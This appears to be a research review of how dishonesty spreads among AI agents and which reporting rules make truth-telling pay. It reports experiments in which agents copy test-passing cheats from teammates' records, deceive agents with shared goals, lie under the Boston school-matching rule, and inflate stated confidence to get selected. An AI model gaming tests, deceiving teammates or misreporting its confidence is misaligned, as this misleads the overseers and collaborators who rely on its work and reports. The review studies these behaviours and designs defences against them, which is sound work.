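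These agents were not responding strategically to dishonest teammates. The system accepted any code that passed the tests, so an agent gained the same from cheating whether or not its teammates cheated. Agents could still have inferred from the record that cheating was permitted, or copied a method from it. Vaid tried to separate these explanations by changing one feature of the record at a time. The rates below come from several experiments with gpt-5.6-luna.

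| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| No cheat, but a statement that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests | 44% |
| A cheat with no label and no such statement | 64% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 96% |

Permission explains part of the effect, since the statement about acceptance raised cheating even though it contained no code to copy. But most agents copied a cheat that nobody had approved. When an AI reviewer had rejected almost every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated. A working cheat seems useful even without approval, because every correct solution fails the faulty test.

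Vaid also tested whether the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, shifted toward its activity when told that cheating was permitted. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was permitted), the activity averaged 0.49 when the model was shown a cheat labelled as accepted and 0.35 when it was shown the same cheat without labels. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the experiments with labels are better evidence.

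Agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the record for one problem were still more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation. When the second problem had an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

### From neighbour to neighbour

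Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

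The gap between 44% and 2% may overstate how much cheating passed directly between neighbours, because Vaid assigned only the planted cheating neighbour at random. Some agents cheated before any neighbour had. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. Honest agents can therefore encourage cheating by showing that honest work fails. The spread also depended on the task, as no agent cheated in networks that worked on a second problem.

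Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. When the planted honest agents posted that the test was faulty, 12% of agents in the networks were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without the warnings. In small teams where the record showed a cheat without a label, a warning cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. A message from the cheater endorsing the cheat made no difference. But when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

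These warnings changed what agents knew about the test and the rules, so their success does not show that agents came to expect more honesty from their teammates. Warnings also work only if agents believe them. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a game in which only some agents know which room is deadly, at least one uninformed agent entered that room in 81% of runs where an informed agent disclosed the danger and in 95% of other runs. Some uninformed agents openly doubted honest warnings.

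### What a teammate says about everyone else

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, varied what a teammate said instead of its code. They ran 420 teams, each with three agents using the same model and a fourth teammate controlled by the researchers. Each of the three agents had a different programming task, again with one faulty test. After all three had run their tests, the fourth teammate either said that it had cheated and that "Everyone does it with these broken suites", said that it had left the test failing and explained why, or stayed silent.

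Across seven models, 66.2% of agents cheated after the admission, 62.9% when the teammate was silent, and 55.7% after the honest message. The average effects are small partly because some models cheated, or refused to cheat, almost regardless of what they heard. Ozer and colleagues found that the messages affected only the other models.

Agents often cheated even when their teammate was silent, which suggests that a shared tendency explains most of this cheating. The instructions may have contributed, because they told agents that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Vaid found that a similar statement greatly increased cheating even when an agent had no cheat to copy.

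Ozer and colleagues' message about "everyone" comes close to changing what an agent expects of others. But the message also described a method and suggested that cheating was acceptable, so the experiment can't separate these influences. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal after the teammate's admission, compared with 3.4% when the teammate said nothing. They may have inferred that the team permitted cheating, or repeated the teammate's excuse.

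Permission to lie can also increase false statements directly. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for resources and declared whom they would attack next. Some made false declarations without being told they could lie. When the researchers explicitly permitted lying, false declarations became more frequent, mainly as bluffs and attempts to divert attention from the real target.

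### When the best response is to do the opposite

Imitation and best response are easiest to separate when they lead to opposite choices. *Exploit or conform?* (Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2026) used such a game, though it concerned cooperation, not honesty. In the Snowdrift game, two players each choose whether to help produce a benefit that both receive. If both help, each gains $2.25. If only one helps, the helper gains $1.50 and the other gains $3. If neither helps, both get nothing. A player therefore earns more by doing the opposite of what the other does.

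If a share *X* of players help, helping earns 1.5 + 0.75*X* on average and refusing earns 3*X*. These are equal when *X* is two-thirds, so a player who expects more than two-thirds of the others to help should refuse.

Klingborg and colleagues kept the payoffs fixed and told three open-weight models what percentage of the community believed that helping was good. The researchers called the choices "action 1" and "action 2" to avoid suggesting that one was kinder. Without instructions on how to use the percentage, the models generally helped less as community support for helping rose. In the simplest version of the prompt, they stopped helping when support reached about two-thirds. When the prompt added that the user cared about conformity and consistency as well as money, the models generally helped more as support rose.

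This is the closest of these experiments to the proposed test, and it shows that models can use information about a community strategically without copying it. But the community's view of what is good is not the same as what its members will do, and the researchers did not ask the models what they expected the other player to choose. A simple best response also doesn't explain why, in the simplest version, helping was least common when 65% to 90% of the community supported it and more common above that range.

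In some versions of the experiment, each model also had to say publicly which action others should take. In these versions of a prisoner's dilemma, where refusing to help always earns more, the models endorsed helping more often as community support for it rose, but they rarely helped. A model's public statements can therefore follow its audience's views while its actions don't. This is not necessarily misreporting, since someone can sincerely think that others should help while refusing to do so.

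### Deception among agents with the same goal

In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation where GPT-5.4 agents gathered resources and wrote to each other freely. Agents with shared goals deceived each other even though the prompts did not mention deception or strategy, which suggests that misreporting does not come only from conflicting interests.

| Agents' goals | Deceptive messages |
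|---|---|
| Shared | 28.65% |
| Competing | 21.65% |
| Mixed | 19.31% |

The gap between shared and competing goals was much larger when the researchers measured deception relative to the number of opportunities to communicate, because competing agents often stopped writing and hoarded resources.

Among agents with shared goals, rounds with impulsive deception outnumbered rounds with planned deception by more than four to one, which fits a common habit or flaw better than a calculated response to expected lies. Among competing agents, planned deception was about four times as common as impulsive deception, but it was mostly withholding information. Between 61% and 93% of the rounds with planned deception contained no deceptive message, so counting only false statements would miss most of this planning.

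Fabrication became two to seven times as common between the early and late rounds, as the settlement's resources dwindled. It may not have spread from agent to agent, because all the agents could have been responding to the same shortage.

Agents can also become more honest after seeing others lie. In the ten-round games described earlier, Shi and colleagues asked agents to rate their trust in each other from 1 to 5 and included the ratings in the next round's prompt. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Claude agents' trust started at 1.00, the lowest possible rating, and rose to 2.92 as they began to follow most of their announcements. GPT-5.2 agents also started with low trust, but they kept breaking nearly all of their announcements, and their trust stayed between about 1.0 and 1.2. The researchers did not vary trust independently of behaviour, so the ratings may have followed the agents' honesty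 without causing it.

Distortion can begin in a group with no malicious agents. In *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026), simulated agents under pressure to conform acted against their own beliefs to agree with their neighbours, although all had the same incentives. In one network, most agents in a cluster had identified the truth but acted as if they had not. When agents gain by agreeing with each other, imitation is a best response, so an experiment without that incentive is needed to show whether distortion also spreads for other reasons.

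### Predicting a group from one agent's response

In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) use an agent's responses to its peers to work out how far a behaviour will spread. They first measure how likely an agent is to make a choice after seeing 0, 1, 2 or more of its last five partners make it. They then look for a stable rate, at which agents who see their partners make the choice keep making it equally often themselves.

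An invented example shows how this would work for misreporting. Suppose an agent misreports 10% of the time when none of its last five partners did, and 12 percentage points more often for each partner that did. Let *m* be the rate among ordinary agents and *s* the share of agents that always misreport. An agent then sees misreports at the rate (1 − *s*)*m* + *s*, so over five partners

*m* = 0.1 + 0.6[(1 − *s*)*m* + *s*].

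| Agents that always misreport | Rate among the other agents |
|---|---|
| none | 25% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 25% | 45% |

An agent that misreports 10% of the time after seeing only honest partners would misreport 25% of the time among copies of itself, because each misreport makes further misreports more likely. Testing it only among honest partners would not reveal this increase.

Magistrali and Shani tested the method on agents that decided whether to dismiss security alerts. In one borderline case, measuring a single agent's response to made-up histories overestimated the group's normal dismissal rate by 18 percentage points. When they instead measured responses in the records of an ordinary group, before adding agents that always dismissed alerts, three predictions were each within one percentage point of the result.

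The prompt awarded points for matching a partner's choice, so the agents had a direct incentive to conform. The method also doesn't show why agents respond to their peers, because imitation, inferred permission and strategic reasoning could all produce the same response curve.

### Evolutionary models of lying and believing

Distortion can spread even if no agent has expectations about the others. In evolutionary models, strategies that earn more become more common, usually because agents copy more successful ones. Something similar could happen if developers kept the most successful agents and replaced the rest.

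Vieira and Fontanari (2025), in *When Less is More*, modelled a population of senders and a population of readers. Each sender sees the result of a coin toss and reports it truthfully or falsely, and a reader believes or disbelieves the report. The sender wins if the reader ends up with the wrong answer, and the reader wins with the right one. Let *x* be the share of senders that lie and *y* the share of readers that believe. If both sides have the same amount at stake, the shares change in proportion to

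*x*(1 − *x*)(2*y* − 1) for liars, and −*y*(1 − *y*)(2*x* − 1) for believers.

Lying spreads whenever more than half the readers believe what they are told, and readers become less trusting whenever most senders lie. Suppose 90% of readers believe, and a sender gains 1 by misleading a reader and loses 1 otherwise. Lying then earns 0.8 on average and telling the truth loses 0.8, so lying spreads. Once most senders lie, readers learn to disbelieve. When most readers disbelieve, truthful reports mislead them, so truth-telling spreads again. In an infinitely large population, this cycle never ends.

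In a finite population, chance eventually ends the cycle by eliminating one strategy on each side. The side with more at stake changes faster, but it is more likely to lose in the long run because the slower side can exploit whichever strategy the faster side has settled on.

These results depend on completely opposed interests. Populations drift towards deception only when it benefits the sender. Capraro, Perc and Vilone (2019), in *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations*, used a similar game with dice to compare different kinds of lie. When a successful lie helped the sender and harmed the reader, most senders ended up lying and most readers ended up disbelieving them. When it harmed both, all senders became honest and all readers believed them.

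### Why adding truth-tellers can backfire

Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, asked whether adding agents that never lie makes a population more honest. Their model has three strategies. Deceivers mislead others, truth-tellers are honest but check nothing, and investigators are honest and pay to check what others say. With the values used in their main experiments, each agent in the left column earns the following amounts against the others:

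| | Deceiver | Truth-teller | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | 0 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| Truth-teller | −0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Investigator | 0.15 | −0.25 | 0 |

The payoffs measure each agent's advantage over the other, so a truth-teller gains against an investigator because the unnecessary check lowers the investigator's payoff. Each of the three strategies beats one of the other two and loses to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors, and the population tends to cycle among them.

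If every agent can meet every other, the payoffs imply three simple rules:

- Deceiving earns more than truth-telling if fewer than 20% of agents investigate.
- Investigating earns more than deceiving if fewer than 30% are truth-tellers.
- Truth-telling earns more than investigating if fewer than half deceive.

If more than 30% of agents are permanently committed to telling the truth, investigators can no longer earn more than deceivers, because too many of their checks are wasted. Investigators disappear, and the remaining agents then do best by deceiving the truth-tellers. If more than 20% of agents are permanently committed to investigating, deceivers can't earn more than truth-tellers, and the remaining agents do best by being honest.

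Song and colleagues' simulations of 900 agents are consistent with this arithmetic. When all agents could interact, deception among the uncommitted agents peaked at about 70% with 30% committed truth-tellers, while truth-telling peaked at about 80% with 20% committed investigators. Each pair of percentages adds up to about 100%, which suggests that they are shares of the whole population and that every uncommitted agent had switched. Adding more committed agents beyond these levels reduced the effect, perhaps partly because fewer agents were left to switch.

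Smaller numbers of committed agents could have large effects when agents interacted only with their neighbours. On a square grid, 13% committed truth-tellers were enough to bring deception to its peak of about 85%. In networks where a few agents had many connections, deception reached about 89% with 2% committed truth-tellers. In the same networks, 1% committed investigators raised truth-telling to about 74%.

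These results seem to conflict with the earlier example, in which truth-committed agents reduced inflation, because Song and colleagues' truth-tellers are also easy to deceive. An agent can refuse to lie and still discount or check what it reads, so the danger comes from combining honesty with credulity. The model also assumes that checks never fail and that agents care about doing better than others, not just about their own results. Its agents copy successful strategies without estimating anyone's honesty. Agents in some other models do make such estimates. In *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (2026), for example, readers judge how likely each message is to be honest before updating their beliefs.

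### When employers stop trusting good applications

Field evidence from a market for freelance programmers shows how a loss of trust can affect people who have misled no one. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com, where workers propose a price and write a short proposal. Before language models became common, a proposal tailored to the job took time to write, so unlike cheap talk, it was a sign of effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Tailoring was also easier for more able workers, so a tailored proposal was evidence of ability.

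Galdin and Silbert measured how closely each proposal matched the job description. Before language models, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26. Afterwards, employers were willing to pay much less for tailored proposals. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, more tailored ones tended to take less effort, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job.

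To estimate the effect of this change alone, they fitted a model to the earlier data and simulated the same market without informative proposals. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers could not easily replace the lost information, because workers' other visible characteristics, such as platform ratings, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. More able workers also tended to have higher costs, which put them at a disadvantage when employers relied more on price.

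The workers bore most of the loss. Average wages fell by 5%, and workers' total gains from the market fell by 4%, even though they no longer spent time writing. Employers gained less than 1%, because lower wages more than made up for hiring less able workers. Employers therefore had little financial reason to restore the old system, although it had served the most able workers better.

The simulation assumes that proposals become completely uninformative and that no new signal of ability replaces them. The real fall in the value of tailored proposals could also have other causes, such as changes in the jobs employers posted. A proposal written by AI can be entirely true, so employers were responding to the loss of a signal that took effort to produce, not necessarily to lies.

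Even so, an able worker who writes each proposal by hand now has less to gain from it, because employers cannot easily tell it from one written by AI. Such a worker has a reason to use the AI tool too, which would make proposals even less informative. Galdin and Silbert's results do not show how many workers switched for this reason and how many just wanted to save time.

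## Which rules remove the need to guess whether others are lying?

In most of the cases so far, an honest agent's best report depended on what it expected others to do. Whoever turns the reports into a decision can sometimes choose a rule that removes this dependence. A rule is strategyproof if reporting the truth is a best response whatever the others report, so an agent under such a rule doesn't need to guess who is lying.

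Many rules make telling the truth the best choice only for an agent that expects everyone else to tell the truth. Such a rule can work well among honest agents but fail once they suspect each other of lying.

### The average and the median

Three agents share a machine that runs jobs in time slots of equal length. Each tells the scheduler how many minutes a slot should last, from 0 to 100. They want 20, 50 and 80. If the scheduler averages their reports and all three are honest, the slots last 50 minutes, which is what the middle agent wants.

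Now the third agent reports 100. The average would rise to 56.7, so the middle agent has to report 30 to bring it back to 50. That is 20 below the truth, even though the middle agent doesn't want to mislead anyone. If it wrongly suspected the third agent of exaggerating, its report of 30 would pull the average down to 43.3.

The first agent, which wants 20, can also respond by reporting 0. The middle agent then returns to 50, and the reports settle at 0, 50 and 100. The middle agent ends up honest only because of the numbers in this example. If the agents wanted 70, 75 and 80 and kept adjusting to each other, their reports would settle at 10, 100 and 100, and nobody could tell from those reports that the three almost agreed.

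Suppose the scheduler instead uses the median, the middle of the three reports. When the third agent says 100, the median of 20, 50 and 100 is still 50, so the middle agent can tell the truth. The third agent gains nothing by exaggerating, because any report above 50 leaves the median where it is, and a report below 50 moves it further from the 80 that the agent wants. The same reasoning applies to every agent, whether or not the other reports are true.

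The median is strategyproof only if preferences have a single peak, meaning that each agent has a favourite result and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose the third agent's jobs fit slots of 80 or 20 minutes but waste most of a 50-minute slot. If the other two agents report 20 and 50, an honest report of 80 makes the median 50, the length the third agent likes least. It does better by falsely reporting 20, which makes the median 20, a length it can use.

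The median also does not reflect how far apart the agents are. If they want 10, 20 and 90, the median is 20 and the average is 40. The median gives the smaller total distance from what they want (80 instead of 100), but the average gives the smaller total of squared distances (3,800 instead of 5,000). The agent that wants 90 cannot show how badly 20 suits it, because a rule that responded to such a report would also reward exaggeration.

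### Dividing a scarce supply

A scheduler usually gives each agent its own amount instead of choosing one number for all. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) studies a planner who visits agents in turn and charges them nothing. Before each agent reports its need, the planner commits to a rule for turning the report into an amount. Each agent wants its full need met, and every unit beyond that leaves it worse off.

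Salamat and colleagues proved that, in this setting, every strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance works like a menu. The planner decides which amounts are available, and each agent receives the one it would choose for itself. The simplest menu contains every amount up to a cap. An agent that needs 50 units gains nothing by asking for 70, because it would get either more than it can use or the same capped amount it would get by asking for 50.

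A cap would have helped the supplier with 80 units and two buyers. When it divided the supply in proportion to orders, buyers that needed 70 and 50 both ordered the maximum of 120 and received 40 each. With a cap of 40, they would receive the same amount but could order what they needed, so the supplier would learn how large the shortage was and who needed more. If one buyer needed only 20, the supplier could raise the cap to 60 for the other. But when both buyers reached the cap, the one with the greater need would get no more than the other.

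A cap makes agents honest about what they want, which may be more than they need. Take the agent with a bias of 0.12 from Crawford and Sobel's model, whose job needs 30 units and who would like 42. If the scheduler commits to granting any request up to a cap of 88 units, which is the best cap for it here, the agent asks for 42 and gets 42. The scheduler's loss is then

*b*² − 4*b*³/3 = 0.0121,

compared with 0.0352 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. The sender's loss falls from 0.0496 to 0.0046. Both gain because the scheduler has given up the right to correct the request. This is a hard promise to keep, since a scheduler that hears 42 can work out that the job needs 30. If agents expect it to act on that, they will start padding their requests again.

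In simulations, Salamat and colleagues found that a planner that ignored strategic reporting could lose much more than one that used only strategyproof rules. The difference was greatest when supplies were neither very scarce nor plentiful. When surplus units harm the agents, a strategyproof rule that leaves gaps in the menu of amounts they can choose from can do better than a simple cap. For example, suppose agents can take only 20 or 60 units, and each surplus unit harms an agent three times as much as a needed unit helps it. An agent that needs 45 units will then take 20, leaving more for later agents.

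### Honest applicants under the Boston rule

Matching rules assign places to applicants who submit ranked lists, such as pupils applying to schools. Until 2005, Boston's public schools used a rule now known as the Boston mechanism. Each school first filled its places with pupils who had ranked it first, in order of priority, and these assignments were final. Schools then filled any remaining places with unassigned pupils who had ranked them second, and so on. A pupil who ranked a popular school first and missed out could find their second choice already full, so the best list depended on what other families were likely to submit.

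Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, worked out what happens when some applicants always rank honestly and others respond strategically. In their example, with names added here, Mia and Leo are strategic and Zoe is honest. Schools A, B and C have one place each. School A gives priority to Leo, then Mia, then Zoe. School B gives priority to Zoe, then Leo, then Mia.

| | Mia | Leo | Zoe |
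|---|---|---|---|
| True ranking | B, A, C | B, C, A | A, B, C |
| Boston, everyone honest | C | B | A |
| Boston, Mia and Leo strategic | A | B | C |
| Deferred acceptance | A | C | B |

If everyone is honest, Mia gets her last choice, so she does better by ranking A first. She then takes A from Zoe, who can't get B either because Leo has already filled it, even though Zoe has the highest priority there. Leo gains the most from the Boston rule in this example without having to lie, because he keeps a school that Zoe could have had by ranking it first.

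Under deferred acceptance, which Boston adopted in 2005, every acceptance is provisional until the process ends. A school drops the pupil it is holding if one with higher priority applies, so applicants don't lose a place at their second choice by trying for their first. Honest ranking is therefore a best response for applicants, whatever others report.

Pathak and Sönmez proved that honest applicants under the Boston rule in effect lose their priority to strategic ones at every school except their own first choice. In the best equilibrium for the strategic applicants, each does at least as well as under deferred acceptance. They also have no reason to teach honest applicants to be strategic, since each one who learns can only harm those who already were. This may explain why the leader of a well-informed parents' group in Boston opposed replacing the rule and asked for more resources to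 help parents choose. Nearly 20% of pupils listed two oversubscribed schools as their top two choices, and the rule left 27% of those pupils without a place. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues showed that many unassigned pupils could have got into a school on their list by ranking the schools differently, and this unfairness was a critical argument in the city's decision to replace the rule.

Some honest applicants gain from the Boston rule, at the expense of other honest applicants who ranked the same school lower. *Playing on a Level Field* (2018) examines large markets in which schools place many pupils in the same priority class, and finds that substantial shares of both honest and strategic pupils prefer the Boston rule. Similar shares of both groups prefer deferred acceptance. The case for a strategyproof rule is therefore stronger if it rests on sparing people from guessing than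 if it rests on getting every honest person a better place.

### Do language models tell the truth under these rules?

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, gave five applicants and five places to language models, using GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each applicant knew everyone's true preferences and submitted a ranked list. The researchers explained how each rule worked but did not name it or mention whether honesty was the best strategy. Besides the Boston rule and deferred acceptance, they tested three others:

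- In random serial dictatorship, applicants take turns in a random order, and each gets the best remaining place on its list.
- In top trading cycles, each applicant points to its favourite place and each place points to its highest-priority applicant. Whenever the pointing forms a closed loop, the applicants in it get the places they point to and leave, and the rest repeat the process.
- Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance looks for applicants that held a place for a while, kept someone else out, and then lost it anyway. It removes those pointless claims and runs deferred acceptance again, which gives some applicants better places but means that lying can pay.

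The table compares the models with people in earlier experiments.

| Rule | Strategyproof for applicants | Honest lists, models | Honest lists, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | no | 87% | about 70% |
| Top trading cycles | yes | mostly 70–90% for Gemini | 56–96% |
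| Boston | no | lowest of the five | about 20% |

Only the figures for the two kinds of deferred acceptance come from closely matched experiments, which used the same instructions and preferences. Both averages are for the markets where participants could gain by lying under the adjusted rule. People were less honest under the rule that rewarded honesty, while the models were more honest under it.

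The models lied often under the Boston rule and usually got better places by doing so, so a general habit of honesty can't explain their results. Under the adjusted rule, their lies often left them worse off. A strategyproof rule doesn't guarantee honest reports. Lying could never help under top trading cycles, yet Gemini was usually less honest under it than under the adjusted rule. GPT-5.2 was usually more honest under top trading cycles, and it was less honest when the researchers described the market as one for jobs rather than for schools or nurseries.

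Models, like people, may therefore not realise that telling the truth is best, which favours simple rules. Almost every model was honest when it only had to list places for its turn to pick. Some models named the rules and their best strategies without prompting, so part of their honesty may come from having read about these rules. They might do worse with a new rule that nobody has written about. The experiment did not vary what the models believed about each other's honesty, so we can't tell whether they understood that the others' honesty didn't matter.

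### When no strategyproof rule is good enough

Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that when a group chooses among three or more outcomes without using chance, and its members may have any preferences, the only strategyproof rule is to let one fixed member decide. This result doesn't apply to the median, which assumes single-peaked preferences, or to the matching rules, which assume that each applicant cares only about its own place. Both assumptions may fail for a team of agents choosing among several research plans.

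When both sides of a match have preferences, as applicants and employers do, no rule can be both stable and strategyproof for everyone, according to a theorem by Alvin Roth that Hoshino and colleagues cite. A match is stable if no applicant and employer would both rather have each other than what they got. Deferred acceptance is stable and gives applicants no reason to misreport, but an employer may still gain by misreporting whom it prefers.

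Strategyproof rules can also miss better assignments. Hoshino and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5% of pupils in New York could have had a school they preferred to the one deferred acceptance gave them. Such estimates can make strategyproof rules look worse than they are, because the estimates assume honest reports. *A Note on the Strategic Vulnerability of the Boston Mechanism* (2025) shows that, in large random markets, the Boston rule gives more pupils their first choice than any other known rule if everyone is honest, but this advantage disappears completely once pupils respond strategically.

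These rules also don't establish facts. An agent that says its tests passed is making a factual claim, not stating a preference. To get the truth from it, a reader needs to be able to check the claim and then reward or punish the agent.

### Why an accuracy score does not stop inflated confidence

Suppose six agents each propose an answer, and a coordinator uses the two answers stated with the most confidence. One way to encourage honesty is to check the answers later and pay each agent 1 minus the squared difference between its stated probability of being right and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If an agent cares only about this payment, it does best to state exactly what it believes, because misstating its confidence by *d* lowers its expected payment by *d*².

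However, agents may also benefit from being chosen. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, show that this can outweigh the score near the cut-off. If selection is worth *b* and the score has weight *η*, an agent that has to exaggerate by *d* to get selected gains by doing so whenever

*b* > *ηd*².

An agent that is 70% sure might have to say 75% to get selected. If selection is worth 0.1 and the score has a weight of 1, exaggerating lowers its expected score by only 0.0025, so it gains overall. It would gain even if it had to claim to be 100% sure, which would lower its expected score by 0.09. If the score's weight were 100, the agent would gain only if it could get selected by exaggerating by less than about 3 percentage points. No weight removes the incentive entirely, because a tiny exaggeration barely lowers the expected score and can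 still get the agent selected.

The other agents' reports determine the cut-off, so each agent again has to guess whether the others are lying. An agent that would be selected if everyone were honest may have to exaggerate if it expects the others to exaggerate.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with a mix of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents on 200 web searches. Telling the agents that selection would benefit them raised their stated confidence by 21.8 percentage points, and 95.8% of those that could cross the cut-off by exaggerating did so. Adding the accuracy score reduced the increase to 7 points, but 51.6% still crossed the cut-off.

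### Paying agents so that selection doesn't tempt them

The simplest rule deducts from an agent's payment exactly what being selected is worth to it. Selection then makes no difference to the agent, so only the accuracy score influences its report. Zhou and colleagues credit this compensated score to earlier work by Craig Boutilier. Their own rule adds a reward for a selected agent whose answer proves right and a charge for the value its selection takes from the other agents.

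For example, suppose there is one place, a right answer is worth 1, and a rival reports 70% confidence. An agent that is 60% sure could win the place by reporting 80%, but it would pay a charge of 0.7 for an expected reward of 0.6. It would expect to lose 0.1, plus another 0.04 from the accuracy score. If it were 80% sure, an honest report would win the place and gain it 0.1 on average. The agent doesn't need to know the rival's report in advance, because an honest report wins the place exactly when winning is worthwhile. Whether the rival is honest doesn't matter to the agent either, though it may matter a great deal to the coordinator, which selects the wrong agent if the first agent honestly reports 60% and the rival's 70% should have been 50%.

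Checking every answer would take a lot of resources, so the rule checks a random sample of all answers, including those the coordinator didn't use. If it checks one in ten, it multiplies the payments that depend on the check by ten, which leaves the average payment unchanged. The agents must not be able to influence which answers it checks.

In a second test, the agents had a tool that showed the expected payoff of each possible report but did not point out the best one.

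| Payment rule | Average distance between report and belief | Agents that crossed the cut-off | Same agents selected as with honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score only | 32.5 points | 75.3% | 0% |
| Compensated score | 0.7 points | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited rule | 1.4 points | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Under the accuracy score alone, more agents crossed the cut-off with the tool than without it. This suggests that agents better at working out their payoffs will exploit a flawed rule more. Both repaired rules worked well, and the simpler one more often led to the same selection as honest reports would have.

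Mistakes matter less under the audited rule. A false report that changes who gets selected lowers an agent's payoff by nearly twice as much as under the compensated score. When Zhou and colleagues had a program choose the reports and added small errors to its payoff estimates, 11.2% of reports wrongly changed the selection under the audited rule, compared with 18.6% under the compensated score. When the coordinator misjudged the value of selection by 5%, the audited rule also reproduced the honest selection more often, though still only 46.5% of the time, compared with about 15% for the compensated score.

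Zhou and colleagues never tested either repaired rule without the tool, so these results don't show that agents can find the honest report by themselves. The guarantee also requires agents to care only about their average payoff in the current round. An agent that wants a good reputation, like the one in the confidence game, has another reason to want to be selected, and the coordinator may not know how to deduct it. Agents could also collude or change their answers to suit the payments.

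Checking fewer answers also makes the payments much more erratic. When one answer in ten was checked, the variance of the payments in the web searches was 15 times as high as with full checking, and in a second task, diagnosing database faults, it was 30 times as high. More than half of the rounds had no check. This variance is harmless for an agent that cares only about its average payment, but an agent that dislikes risk or learns from a few rounds might respond quite differently.

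### Punishing false statements or misleading ones

A checker can also penalise bad reports, but it must then decide whether to penalise false statements or reports that leave the reader with a false belief. Bertomeu and Cheynel compare the two penalties in their model, where the literal answer to a form's question differs from what the reader needs to know.

As in the earlier example, a higher penalty for false statements reduces exaggeration but leaves the reader less well informed. A higher penalty for misleading the reader has the opposite effects. The table shows what the equations imply when true values and the quirks of the form vary equally and the penalty for misleading has a high weight of 100.

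| Weight of the penalty for false statements | Average inflation (standard deviations) | Reader's remaining uncertainty | Sender's expected penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 1% | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.01% | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | under 0.01% | 5.0 |

The reader learns almost everything under all three versions, but the sender loses far less under the middle one. With a weight of 10, the sender loses a lot because it can't fully correct the form's quirks without making a false statement. With a weight of 0.1, it exaggerates so much that even a small penalty adds up. Bertomeu and Cheynel conclude that the best policy combines very high penalties for misleading with some tolerance for false statements.

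Their conclusion assumes that readers know how much senders inflate. When agents are still guessing about each other, a penalty for misleading can punish an honest agent for its reader's suspicion. Suppose an agent is 80% sure and says so, but the reader subtracts ten points and acts on 70%. The statement is true, so only a penalty for misleading would apply, and it gives the agent a reason to say 90%. To avoid that penalty, the agent has to guess how much its reader will discount. A strong penalty for false statements is cruder, but an agent can avoid it without knowing anything about the reader.

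Bertomeu and Cheynel also consider a penalty that grows when a report is both false and misleading. Used alone, it would spare both the agent that truthfully says 80% and the well-meaning agent that says 90% so that a sceptical reader will act on 80%. Senders would pass on half of the form's quirks, so readers would learn more than under a penalty for false statements alone. If it were combined with very high penalties for misleading, readers could in theory learn nearly everything while the sender incurred almost no penalty.

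A checker can often show that an agent's statement was false by comparing it with a log of what the agent did. Showing that the statement was misleading in this model's sense would be harder, because the checker would also have to find out what the agent believed and what the reader concluded.
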